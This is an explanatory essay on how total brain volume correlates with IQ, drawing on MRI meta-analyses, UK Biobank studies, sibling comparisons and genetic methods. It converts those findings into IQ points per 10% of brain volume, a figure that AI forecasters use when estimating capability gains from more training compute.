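# Brain differences behind human intelligence, and what they imply for AI scaling forecasts

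## What is being compared: IQ scores, brains and AI training compute

People differ widely in how well they do on tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary, and psychologists summarize their results as an intelligence quotient, or IQ. Researchers have long searched the brain for physical features that correlate with IQ, such as its overall size, the number of its cells, the thickness and wiring of its parts and the speed of its reactions. Most of the links they have found are modest. The findings now interest some people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers can make AI systems larger and train them with more computation, and forecasters want to know how much more capable this will make them. Human brains also vary in size, so they look like a source of evidence.

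Beren Millidge's *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) describes a puzzle about human intelligence. A machine learning model's error falls slowly as its size or training data grows, so a sizeable improvement takes a model many times larger. Human brains normally differ in volume by less than a factor of two. If they followed the same rule, people should be almost equally able, and Millidge thought it plain that they are not. Millidge claimed that people with the very lowest IQ scores find even simple intellectual tasks extremely hard and, without giving figures, that people with the very highest produce most intellectual advances. There is good support for the milder claim that test scores are linked to real differences at school and at work, though psychologists argue over how strong the link is.

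The puzzle arises only if brains follow something like the rule for AI models. Millidge based that premise mainly on comparisons between species, and one reader of the post rejected it outright. Millidge proposed four possible solutions but was not confident in any of them.

### How an IQ score is built

An IQ test has several kinds of questions, such as completing patterns, defining words or repeating strings of digits. The number of correct answers is the raw score. The publisher has already given the test to a large sample of people of each age, and it ranks the raw score against those of people the same age as the test-taker. It then converts this rank to a score on a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

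The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread, and about 68% of a normally distributed population lies within one SD of the mean. An IQ score is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of SDs above or below the mean that matches the person's rank among people of the same age. Someone who outscores 84% of them has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115. Outscoring about 98% gives an IQ of 130, and outscoring 99.9% gives roughly 145.

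The bell shape of the IQ distribution comes from the scoring, so fifteen points need not mean the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. A race official could place runners on a normal curve in the same way from their finishing order alone, without knowing how many seconds separated them. The performance that earns a score of 100 also changes over time. Through the twentieth century, people in many countries did better and better on the same tests, and publishers reset the mean to 100 with each revision.

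Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) converts SDs to ranks in an imagined profession of two million people. One SD above the median is about rank 300,000, two SDs is rank 50,000, three is rank 2,700 and four is rank 63. Five SDs is just above the best person in the field. Finding someone at six SDs would mean searching 500 Earths, and at seven SDs 400,000. No one that far above the median has ever been tested, so nobody knows what ability such a number would describe. This matters because forecasters apply the same conversion to AI systems, turning a model's percentile on an exam designed for people into a number of SDs.

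The 2026 forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* defends treating IQ points as roughly equal steps by citing item response theory, a scoring method that does not grade people on a curve. Psychologists using this method estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, assuming that the chance of a right answer rises with ability along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. For a typical question, the chance goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though for some it takes 25 and for others 70 or more. Between IQ 70 and about 145, these scores have an almost linear relationship with scores based on rank.

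That is some reassurance about the middle of the range, but the S-shape is an assumption. If we stretched the ability scale in one place and bent the curves to match, the model would fit the same answers equally well. The writer concedes that any scale that keeps people in the same order is formally valid, and prefers this one because it is simple. According to the same post, there are no good statistics above 145.

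IQ tests combine many kinds of question because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed early in the twentieth century that a common factor lies behind this pattern. Psychologists call it g, the general intelligence factor, and extract it with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying variables that could reproduce the correlations among many tests. On a typical test, g accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people, and psychologists often treat a broad IQ score as an estimate of a person's g. But g is a statistical summary whose value depends somewhat on which tests go into the analysis, and a strong g does not show that any single property of the brain produces it.

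### Correlation, variance explained and slope

Most of the brain evidence takes the form of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variance explained, where variance is the SD squared. With r = 0.3, one quantity accounts for 9% of the variance in the other. The slope is a separate matter. It is the amount by which the outcome changes for a given change in the supposed cause, and it follows from the correlation and the two spreads:

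slope = r × (SD of the outcome ÷ SD of the cause)

Suppose wheat farmers in a valley all use nearly the same amount of fertiliser, averaging 100 kg a field with an SD of 5 kg. Harvests average 60 bags a field with an SD of 10 bags, because soil and pests vary a great deal. The correlation between fertiliser and harvest is 0.3, so fertiliser explains only 9% of the variance in harvests, but it could still have a large effect. The slope is 0.3 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.6 bags per kilogram. If that slope held, another 100 kg a field would add 60 bags and double the harvest.

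On the plain, harvests have the same average and spread, and the correlation is again 0.3, but farmers disagree about how much fertiliser to use, and the SD of the dose is 50 kg. The slope is 0.06 bags per kilogram, so another 100 kg adds six bags. The slope is ten times steeper in the valley, despite the same correlation, purely because the dose varies so little there.

Brain size differs little from person to person, so it can explain a small share of the variance in IQ even when each extra 10% of brain size goes with a noticeable number of IQ points. Predicting what a much bigger brain would do therefore requires the slope, meaning the number of IQ points that go with a given increase in brain size, and a low correlation does not show that the slope is small.

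In the valley example, the inference can fail in two ways. Farmers who spread slightly more fertiliser may also weed more carefully, in which case weeding explains part of the slope. And a field with 200 kg of fertiliser would be 20 SDs above the valley's average. No farmer there has tried that much, and it might burn the crop.

### The parts of the brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that process signals and pass them on. Millidge's *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts 16 billion of them in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and about 70 billion in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back that helps control movement. Learning works largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, the junctions where neurons meet. A pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex, has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

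The cortex is the folded outer layer of the cerebrum. It is a few millimetres thick and contains the cell bodies of its neurons and most of their synapses. The white matter beneath it consists of bundles of long fibres that carry signals between regions. Myelin, a fatty sheath around many of the fibres, speeds up the signals and makes the tissue white.

Multiplying 16 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives 16 trillion to 160 trillion synapses in the cerebrum. This tenfold uncertainty is far larger than the difference in size between any two ordinary brains. Researchers cannot count a living person's synapses, so they measure brain volume on a scan and use it as a proxy for the number of neurons and synapses.

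### Training compute and scaling laws

The closest thing to a synapse in an AI model is a parameter, one of the numbers that training adjusts. A language model starts with random parameters. During pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a program feeds it text, checks how well it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward the model for solving problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

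Training compute totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) quoted this figure with some alarm in *backslashN's Shortform*, as a problem for treaties that would police AI by counting chips.

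Training compute totals have become harder to interpret. When officials were drafting the European Union's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data, train small models from large ones and teach models to reason, and the usual accounting can miss much of it.

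Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters use a measure called effective compute. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one operation in 2025 counts as ten at 2020 standards. A developer can gain an OOM of effective compute by buying ten times as many operations, by finding algorithms ten times as efficient, or by combining smaller gains in both.

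A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The error is usually the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example of a model that is shown "I really like" when the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.11. Researchers also call the average log-perplexity.

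The curves are typically power laws, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor cuts the error by a fixed proportion. For example, if the exponent were 0.1, and ignoring any error that no model could remove, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the error by 10^−0.1, or 0.79, a cut of about a fifth. A 10% increase would cut the error by about 1%. Such a formula would therefore predict almost the same performance from two human brains that differ by 10%, which is Millidge's puzzle.

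But loss is not a test score, and the two can change at very different rates. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, treating this measure as central to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The models became much more useful during the slower period. Because the loss changed so little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training. Pretraining loss leaves out those stages, as Kaplan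 (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and they are where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

OpenAI's figures come from a small set of its own code, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted them. OpenAI also plots loss against date, so readers cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

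### The forecasters' question

Some AI forecasts use the link between slightly larger brains and somewhat higher IQs to estimate how much more capable an AI system would become with ten times more training compute. Davidson uses the relationship between brain size and ability as one of several kinds of evidence on how AI will advance, and Greenblatt uses the correlation between brain size and IQ in a similar way. Both convert a slope measured across small human differences into a rate of capability gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute.

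Comparing brains with AI models requires deciding what "ten times" refers to, and the choice changes the result considerably. Brain volume looks most like a model's parameter count. But developers who want the most from their compute increase parameters and training data together, and ten times as much of both takes about 100 times the compute. One could instead match brain size to the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, which would be only ten times greater for a brain ten times larger.

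Human brains are also harder to compare than AI models in a scaling experiment, where an engineer can train one design at several sizes without changing anything else. A reader who replied to Millidge's post observed that people's brains differ in development, health and many small genetic details as well as in volume, as if every training run used slightly different settings and chips with different faults.

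Davidson adds that an AI system may far outdo people at some tasks and lag behind them at others, and that it could take over a good deal of work while still being weak overall. A single IQ-like score would not show this.

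## Brain scans: how total brain volume relates to test scores

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the brains of living people and compared the results with scores on mental tests. Few researchers now dispute that people with larger brains score higher on average. But estimates of the correlation range from 0.19 to 0.51, and the slope a forecaster uses depends heavily on which estimate they pick.

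### From a scan to a correlation

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves to build a three-dimensional picture from small cubes called voxels, with different tissues appearing lighter or darker. Much of the evidence on brain volume and test scores comes from the UK Biobank, a health study that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers aged 40 to 69 and has since scanned tens of thousands of them. Its scans use voxels that measure one millimetre on each side. Software evens out the brightness of the picture, labels each voxel as grey matter (mostly cell bodies and synapses), white matter or the fluid around the brain, and adds up the volume of each.

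Researchers measure total brain volume in different ways. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) counts grey matter, white matter and fluid, while the UK Biobank's own staff leave out the fluid. The two totals correlate at 0.91. Other researchers use intracranial volume, the whole space inside the skull.

A plain correlation between brain volume and test scores can mislead. Taller people tend to have larger brains. Older people have smaller brains and do worse on many tests. Men have larger brains than women but almost the same average scores. Researchers therefore use regression to estimate how scores vary with brain volume among people who are alike in height, age and sex.

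Nave and colleagues controlled for sex, age, height and 40 summary measures of genetic ancestry. Even within one country, families from different regions may differ slightly in body size and also in their schools or living standards, which could make brain size and test scores correlate without any biological link. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.21 without the ancestry measures and 0.19 with them. Replacing them with birthplace and neighbourhood deprivation also gave 0.19. Controls like these account only for factors that researchers measured, so they cannot show whether larger brains cause higher scores.

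### Why the early estimates were too high

Before MRI, researchers measured heads from the outside. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that found a correlation of about 0.19 between external head size and intelligence. External head size is only a rough measure of brain size, so we would expect scans to give a higher figure.

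Early brain scans gave a much higher correlation between total brain volume and test scores than later ones did. The first MRI study, published in 1991, scanned 40 college students and became known for a correlation of 0.51. That figure was for the 20 men, while the correlation for the 20 women was 0.33. With only 20 people, a result of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8.

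Estimates of the correlation between total brain volume and test scores fell as samples grew. A 2003 meta-analysis of 858 people found 0.37. McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis of 1,530 people found 0.29, though its best-known figure is 0.33, which includes a statistical correction that the other estimates lack. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled results from 8,036 people and found 0.24. Nave and colleagues then found 0.19 in 13,608 UK Biobank volunteers, a sample about 70% larger than those of all earlier studies combined.

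Part of the fall reflects publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to print them. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 5% of the time. In a study of 40 people, that requires a correlation above about 0.31. If the true correlation is 0.24, a study of that size reaches significance only when chance pushes its result upward, so published results from small studies tend to be too high.

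For the 2015 meta-analysis, Pietschnig's team looked for unpublished correlations between brain volume and test scores, and got many of them by writing to the researchers who had the data. The published correlations averaged 0.30 and the unpublished ones 0.17.

Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, did not accept that gap as proof of bias. They applied a p-curve test to 19 significant results. If researchers had tried one analysis after another until something passed the 5% threshold, many p-values would be just under it. Most were far below it, as expected from a real effect. This is good evidence that the link exists, but weaker evidence about its size, because the p-curve is poor at detecting inflation from small samples.

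### Hundreds of ways to pool the same studies

Meta-analysts also reach different answers because they make different choices. Some include only healthy adults, while others add children or patients. Some adjust each correlation for flaws in the original study. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tried all the reasonable choices in turn, a method called multiverse analysis. To show the danger of relying on a single set of choices, they cite a well-known paper that found hurricanes with female names to be deadlier. Other researchers later identified 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the same data, and only 37 gave a significant result in that direction.

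The 2022 meta-analysis is the largest so far on brain volume and IQ. It includes 454 correlations from 194 independent samples, with 26,764 people in the main analysis. The abstract lists 86 studies, but the methods section lists 86 carried over from 2015 plus 57 found since.

The team selected data by the participants' age, whether they were healthy, and how well the test measured g. Each criterion had three settings, which makes 27 selections of data. The team then combined four ways of expressing a correlation with four ways of averaging, for 16 methods of calculation and 432 analyses (27 × 16) in total. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. The most extreme came from small subsets of the data and were the least precise.

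As a second check, the team computed the average correlation in each of 100,000 random subsets of the 123 samples of healthy people. Half of those averages lay between 0.24 and 0.26, so the result doesn't depend on a few studies.

For healthy people, the main estimate of the correlation was 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for samples in which IQ varied less than in the population. For patients with conditions such as schizophrenia or autism, it was 0.21 before the correction and 0.20 after. The result was the same for children and adults, and for men and women.

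The team also checked for publication bias, with mixed results. Two methods that estimate how many weak results are missing from the literature lowered the estimated correlation to 0.21 and 0.20, while two others showed no sign of bias. Correlations in healthy samples also fell by about 0.05 per decade of publication, and the decline remained after the team allowed for the quality of the tests.

The true correlation between total brain volume and test scores may be higher than Pietschnig and colleagues estimated, although they concluded that their estimates are an upper limit. Publication bias raises the average correlation, but poor tests lower it. In their meta-analysis, the average was 0.31 for samples that took tests rated excellent and 0.19 for those that took tests rated good. They acknowledge that better measurement could produce larger correlations.

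### What a two-minute test misses

Nave and colleagues relied on a test of 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit. On a test that short, a lucky guess or a moment's distraction can move a person's score a good deal. When UK Biobank volunteers took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Psychologists call this figure the test's reliability. Random error in the scores hides part of any link between ability and brain volume, and there is a standard correction for it:

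corrected r = observed r ÷ √reliability

The correction divides by the square root of the reliability because reliability compares two noisy scores, whereas the correlation with brain volume involves only one. With an observed correlation of 0.19 and a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.19 ÷ 0.775, or 0.25. With a reliability of 0.69, it is 0.23. The true correction is probably a little smaller, since Nave and colleagues averaged the scores of people who had taken the test several times, and an average is more reliable than a single attempt. Even so, correcting for reliability brings the lowest modern estimate close to those of the meta-analyses.

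Using better tests had a similar effect. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, studied volunteers aged 44 to 81 from the same project, which had added three tests by then. In the new tests, participants completed a pattern with a missing piece, matched symbols to numbers against the clock, and touched numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on). The fourth test was the one Nave and colleagues had used. A total of 18,426 people had a scan and at least one test score, and about 8,000 had all four scores.

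Cox and colleagues used factor analysis, rather than a simple sum of the scores, to separate g from the other influences on each score, such as luck and lapses of attention. The correlation between brain volume and g was 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300). In an earlier release of the UK Biobank data, some of the same researchers had found a correlation of 0.177 between brain volume and the reasoning test alone.

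Adding tests does not raise the correlation with brain volume if the extra tests are unreliable. Nave and colleagues also built scores for g by combining their reasoning test with three others, and the correlations with brain volume stayed between 0.18 and 0.21. One of the added tests measured visual memory, and people's scores on it from different occasions correlated at only about 0.21.

Test quality may not account for the whole gap between 0.19 and 0.276, because Cox and colleagues adjusted for sex and age but not for height or ancestry. When they let the correlation differ by sex, it was 0.26 for women and 0.21 for men, which is odd because their pooled figure of 0.276 would normally fall between the two. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. The safest estimate is in the high 0.20s.

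Gignac and Bates argued for a higher figure still. They took 32 samples of healthy adults from the 2015 meta-analysis and corrected for range restriction, which arises when the people in a study are more alike than the population. Suppose a sample of university students has an IQ SD of 12 instead of 15, and the observed correlation is 0.27. The ratio of the two SDs, u, is 1.25, and the formula is:

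corrected r = u × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

This gives 0.33. Across the real samples, the correction was smaller and raised the average from 0.27 to 0.30. Gignac and Bates did not correct for unreliability, because only one of the studies had reported reliability.

They then graded each study by how thoroughly it had measured intelligence. An excellent study used at least nine tests covering three or more kinds of ability, with at least 40 minutes of testing. The corrected correlation was 0.21 for studies with fair measurement, 0.32 for good and 0.39 for excellent, and they judged that the true figure is about 0.40.

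The group of studies with excellent tests contained only 565 people in 13 samples. When Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the calculation with the studies that had appeared since, making the same choices, they got 0.34, and none of their 432 analyses reached 0.40. In their data, the small group of studies with fair tests gave 0.33, higher than the group with good tests, so the correlation did not rise steadily with test quality. The 0.40 estimate therefore looks like a result of small, early samples, although the argument behind it is sound. Test scores always contain some error, so a perfect measure of g would correlate with brain volume more strongly than any real test does.

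Studies from 2025 and 2026 have larger samples but look mainly at finer features of the brain. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (2025) relates g to the shape of the cortex in 40,383 UK Biobank participants and two smaller groups. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (2026) relates g to the brain's wiring in 37,284 UK Biobank participants. For total volume, *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) still uses about 0.24 as the established correlation.

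### Age in older samples

Brains shrink in later life, and scores on tests of speed and reasoning fall. A sample that mixes people of 45 with people of 80 will therefore show a correlation between brain volume and scores even if the two are unrelated among people of the same age. Any study of older adults has to adjust for this, and Cox and colleagues corrected both the scans and the test scores for age.

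Even after the adjustment, brain volume in old age reflects both the size a brain once reached and the damage it has since suffered, and both could affect test scores. Two women of 75 may have brains of the same volume because one always had a small brain while the other had a large one and lost tissue to disease. Intracranial volume helps to separate the two effects, because the skull does not shrink along with the brain. In UK Biobank data, *Predicting brain volumes from anthropometric and demographic features* (2026) found that intracranial volume depends mainly on sex, while brain tissue volume is more sensitive to age.

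In *Beyond a bigger brain*, Ritchie, Booth and colleagues (2015) studied 672 people in their seventies and found that brain volume explained about 12% of the variance in g, a correlation of about 0.35. The participants took a comprehensive set of tests, which raises the correlation, so this result doesn't by itself show that the link strengthens with age.

Comparisons of age groups within the same study suggest that age has little effect on the correlation between brain volume and test scores. Cox and colleagues split their sample at 63 and found correlations of 0.29 in the younger half and 0.31 in the older, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nave and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.15, among people aged 62 and over, but the drop was within the margin of error. In the 2022 meta-analysis, test scores correlated slightly more strongly with intracranial volume than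 with brain tissue volume (0.28 against 0.24 in healthy people). That difference was not significant either, but it doesn't support the idea that tissue loss in old age produces most of the link.

### From a correlation to IQ points

The slope formula needs the spread of brain volume as well as the correlation. Among 20,327 UK Biobank participants, Cox and colleagues report a mean volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres and an SD of 111, or 9.5% of the mean. Healthy adults can still differ widely. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* describes a study of 46 adults whose largest brain, at 1,499 cubic centimetres, was about 54% bigger than the smallest, at 975.

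The 9.5% figure pools men and women, and the gap between their averages widens the spread. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.41 SDs for that gap. If these are SDs within each sex, and about half the sample is female, the pooled variance is 1 + 1.41² ÷ 4, or about 1.5 times the variance within each sex. The SD within one sex is then 9.5% ÷ √1.5, or about 7.8% of the mean.

A 10% difference in brain volume corresponds to an average difference of r × 15 × 10 ÷ SD IQ points, where r is the correlation between brain volume and IQ, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and SD is the standard deviation of brain volume as a percentage of its mean. For r = 0.24 and an SD of 9.5%, that is 3.8 points.

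| Correlation | IQ points per 10%, SD of 9.5% (sexes pooled) | IQ points per 10%, SD of 7.8% (within one sex) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (UK Biobank, one short test) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.24 (2022 meta-analysis, uncorrected) | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.276 (UK Biobank, four tests) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.29 (2022 meta-analysis, corrected) | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.40 (highest published claim for good tests) | 6.3 | 7.7 |

The right-hand column is the better guide for studies that compare people of the same sex or adjust for sex, as Cox and colleagues did. Nave and colleagues expressed their correlation in units of the pooled spread, so the middle column is the one to compare it with. They also estimated directly that each extra 100 cubic centimetres of grey and white matter went with an extra 0.17 SDs on the reasoning test. Ten percent of an average brain is 117 cubic centimetres, which gives 0.2 SDs, or 3.0 IQ points,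 the same as in the table.

A reasonable central estimate is about 5 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume. The figure could be as low as 3 if the estimates based on the short test and strict controls are right, or nearly 8 if Gignac and Bates are right.

These are differences between averages, and people with brains of the same size vary in g almost as much as people in general. If the correlation is 0.276, brain volume explains 7.6% of the variance in g, and the SD among people with the same brain size would be 14.4 points instead of 15. In a random pair of people of the same sex and age, the one with the larger brain will have the higher g about 59% of the time.

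Nave and colleagues plotted reasoning scores against brain volume and found that the slope seemed to flatten, or even disappear, among people with unusually small or large brains. Even their sample of 13,608 included few such people, so the shape of the curve at the extremes is uncertain. Some of them may also have had medical conditions that affected brain growth. But there is no sign in the scans that the slope gets steeper as brains get larger.

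## Sibling and genetic studies: whether larger brains cause higher scores

The slope of about 5 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume comes from comparing unrelated people, who also differ in upbringing, ancestry and health. Any of these could affect both brain volume and test scores. To predict the effect of a bigger brain, a forecaster needs only the part of the slope that the extra volume causes. Researchers have tried to isolate that part by comparing siblings and by tracing the effects of particular genes.

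### How the link could arise without size mattering

Family resources could explain the link between brain size and test scores. Well-fed, healthy children grow larger heads, and parents who can pay for good food can usually pay for books and a good school too. Skull growth depends partly on childhood resources, according to *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background*. *Parental education and income are linked to offspring cortical brain structure* (2024) found that 9-to-11-year-olds with more educated parents had a larger cortical surface. But parents also pass on their genes, so this finding does not show that money or schooling enlarges brains. Health could also contribute to the link, since a severe infection in infancy can stunt the brain and lower later test scores.

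People's choice of partners can also create a link. Suppose that for generations people who did well at school tended to marry people with large heads. Their children would inherit genes for both traits, and people with larger heads would tend to have higher scores even if neither trait affected the other. Lee and Morris (2025) call this cross-assortative mating, and give the example of people with higher IQs preferring taller partners.

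### Comparing siblings

Full siblings share parents, ancestry and usually a home, but their genes differ by chance. Each parent carries two copies of nearly every stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random. A father might carry one variant that enlarges the brain and another, on a different chromosome, that raises IQ. He passes these on independently, so a child who gets one is no more likely than a sibling to get the other. If the sibling with the larger brain still tends to score higher, neither the family's wealth nor the parents' choice of each other can be the reason.

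Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared brain size and cognitive ability within 36 pairs of siblings. Earlier scanning studies had found an average correlation of about 0.4 between the two, but the team found essentially none within families.

That result once looked like strong evidence against a causal effect, but 36 pairs are too few to rule one out. A correlation of zero in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about −0.33 to 0.33, though it is evidence against a within-family correlation as high as 0.4. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.18 would take about 240 pairs.

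*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) included far more people. Among 1,022 participants in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that recruited many twins and their siblings, brain volume measured by MRI had a within-family correlation of 0.18 with intelligence. Repeating the analysis with head circumference in 2,698 people from a Minnesota study of twins and families gave a correlation of 0.19. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than once in a thousand tries in either sample.

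Both figures include a correction for unreliable tests, which matters more when comparing siblings than when comparing unrelated people. Siblings resemble each other in ability, so subtracting one sibling's score from the other's removes much of the real variation but none of the random error. If error makes up 10% of the variance in scores, and siblings' true abilities correlate at 0.4, error makes up about 16% of the variance in the differences between siblings' scores.

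How much the correlation shrinks within families depends on which population estimate is used for comparison. The within-family correlation of 0.18 is 72% of Lee and Morris's estimate of about 0.25 for the raw correlation, 65% of the 0.276 that Cox and colleagues found with four tests, and 45% of the 0.40 that Gignac and Bates argued for.

A ratio of correlations equals a ratio of slopes only if the spreads of brain volume and ability shrink by the same factor within families, and they very nearly do. Heritability, the share of a trait's variance that goes with genetic differences between people, was 90% for total brain volume in a Dutch twin sample described in *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development*, and Posthuma (2002) used 80% for g. If siblings are alike only because they share half of their variable genes, they should correlate at about 0.45 in brain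 volume and 0.40 in g. Converting from correlations to slopes then changes the slope by only about 4%.

Sibling comparisons can't rule out some other explanations for the link between brain size and scores. One child may have been born early, or had a serious illness that the other didn't. A more able child might seek out experiences that enlarge the brain. Geneticists have used other methods to address these possibilities.

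### Genetic correlation

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers take people's DNA and test millions of sites, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Each common variant typically has a tiny effect. With results for two traits, researchers can calculate the genetic correlation, the degree to which the same variants influence both:

genetic correlation = genetic covariance ÷ √(genetic variance of trait 1 × genetic variance of trait 2)

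Genetic covariance measures how much genetic effects on the two traits vary together. A genetic correlation of 1 means that variants that raise one trait raise the other in proportion, while a correlation of 0 means that effects on one trait do not predict effects on the other.

Hagenaars, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health*, estimated a genetic correlation of 0.25 between intracranial volume and scores on the UK Biobank's short reasoning test. They used LD score regression, which relies on people inheriting neighbouring genetic variants together, so that a variant with many close neighbours acts as a marker for more of the genome. If two traits share genetic causes, such variants should show stronger matching associations with both. Confounding that affects all variants alike does not produce this pattern.

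Hagenaars and colleagues found a higher genetic correlation, 0.44, between intracranial volume and having a university degree, and Lee and colleagues found 0.41 with years of education. These are poor substitutes for the test-score figure, because education also depends on family background. Other researchers found a genetic correlation of 0.53 between intracranial volume and household income, which suggests that social differences between families inflate some of these estimates.

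Jansen and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, using data from 47,316 people for brain volume and 269,867 for intelligence. They linked 343 genes to brain volume, and 92 of these were also linked to intelligence. Many of the 92 help control how cells grow and divide. The team could not show that these genes are especially active in any one part of the cortex.

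A genetic correlation of 0.24 sounds much weaker than it is, because the two traits are so heritable. The part of the ordinary correlation that comes from shared genes is:

genetic correlation × √(heritability of brain volume × heritability of g)

With values of 0.24, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.20. Corley, Fahey and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of early adversity and education*, put the heritability of cognitive ability at about 50%. Using that figure in place of 0.8 would lower the result to 0.16. Lee and colleagues' sibling estimate of 0.18 falls between the two. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because cross-assortative mating can inflate a genetic correlation estimated from unrelated people.

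### Testing the direction of cause

A gene might influence brain size and intelligence through separate pathways. But if larger brains cause higher intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also tend to raise test scores. A variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could instead improve how synapses work.

Jansen and colleagues found this lopsided pattern. The 24 variants most strongly linked to larger brain volume all went with higher intelligence. By chance, all 24 would point the same way about once in 8 million tries. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence, only 151, or 62%, went with larger brains. Lee and colleagues measured the same asymmetry between head size and years of education at 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that one trait is fully a genetic cause of the other.

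Lee and Morris, one of whom led the 2019 sibling study, still advise caution because the perfect agreement weakened when later, larger studies found more variants linked to brain size. They suggest that volume may stand in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions.

Jansen and colleagues also used Mendelian randomization, which treats the random inheritance of genetic variants as a natural experiment. For each variant linked to brain volume, they divided its effect on intelligence by its effect on volume, then combined the ratios. They estimated that a brain one SD larger raises intelligence by 0.154 SDs. One SD of brain volume is 7.8% within each sex, so this implies about 3 IQ points per 10% increase in volume.

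The same analysis estimated the effect of intelligence on brain volume at 0.139 SDs, almost as large as the effect in the other direction. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, by other researchers, found that people with a genetic tendency to higher ability had a larger cortical surface in every age group studied. Some of this may be an artefact, because a variant that raises intelligence by enlarging the brain will appear among the intelligence variants and make it look as if intelligence enlarges brains.

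The evidence from infancy is harder to explain by reverse causation, because schooling cannot have enlarged an infant's head. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that genetic variants for a larger infant head were associated with better performance on intelligence tests, but found no such effect for birth weight or length. All these analyses still assume that the variants affect intelligence only through size, which could easily be false if a gene controls cell growth throughout the brain.

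### How much of the genetic influence on IQ passes through size

Corley and colleagues asked whether genetic variants linked to IQ work by adding grey matter. They ran a genome-wide association study (GWAS) of reasoning scores in 89,748 UK Biobank participants. They then calculated polygenic scores for just over 5,200 others by adding up the variants each person carries, weighted by their estimated effects.

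People with a polygenic score one SD higher had cognitive ability 0.181 SDs higher, holding grey matter constant. Grey matter was strongly linked to ability (0.327), but the polygenic score had almost no link to grey matter (0.032, not statistically significant). The indirect effect through grey matter is the product of these two links, about 0.010 SDs. (The researchers reported 0.023, but that is the top of their confidence interval, and 0.010 is the middle.) They concluded that the polygenic score's effect on ability did not pass through grey matter.

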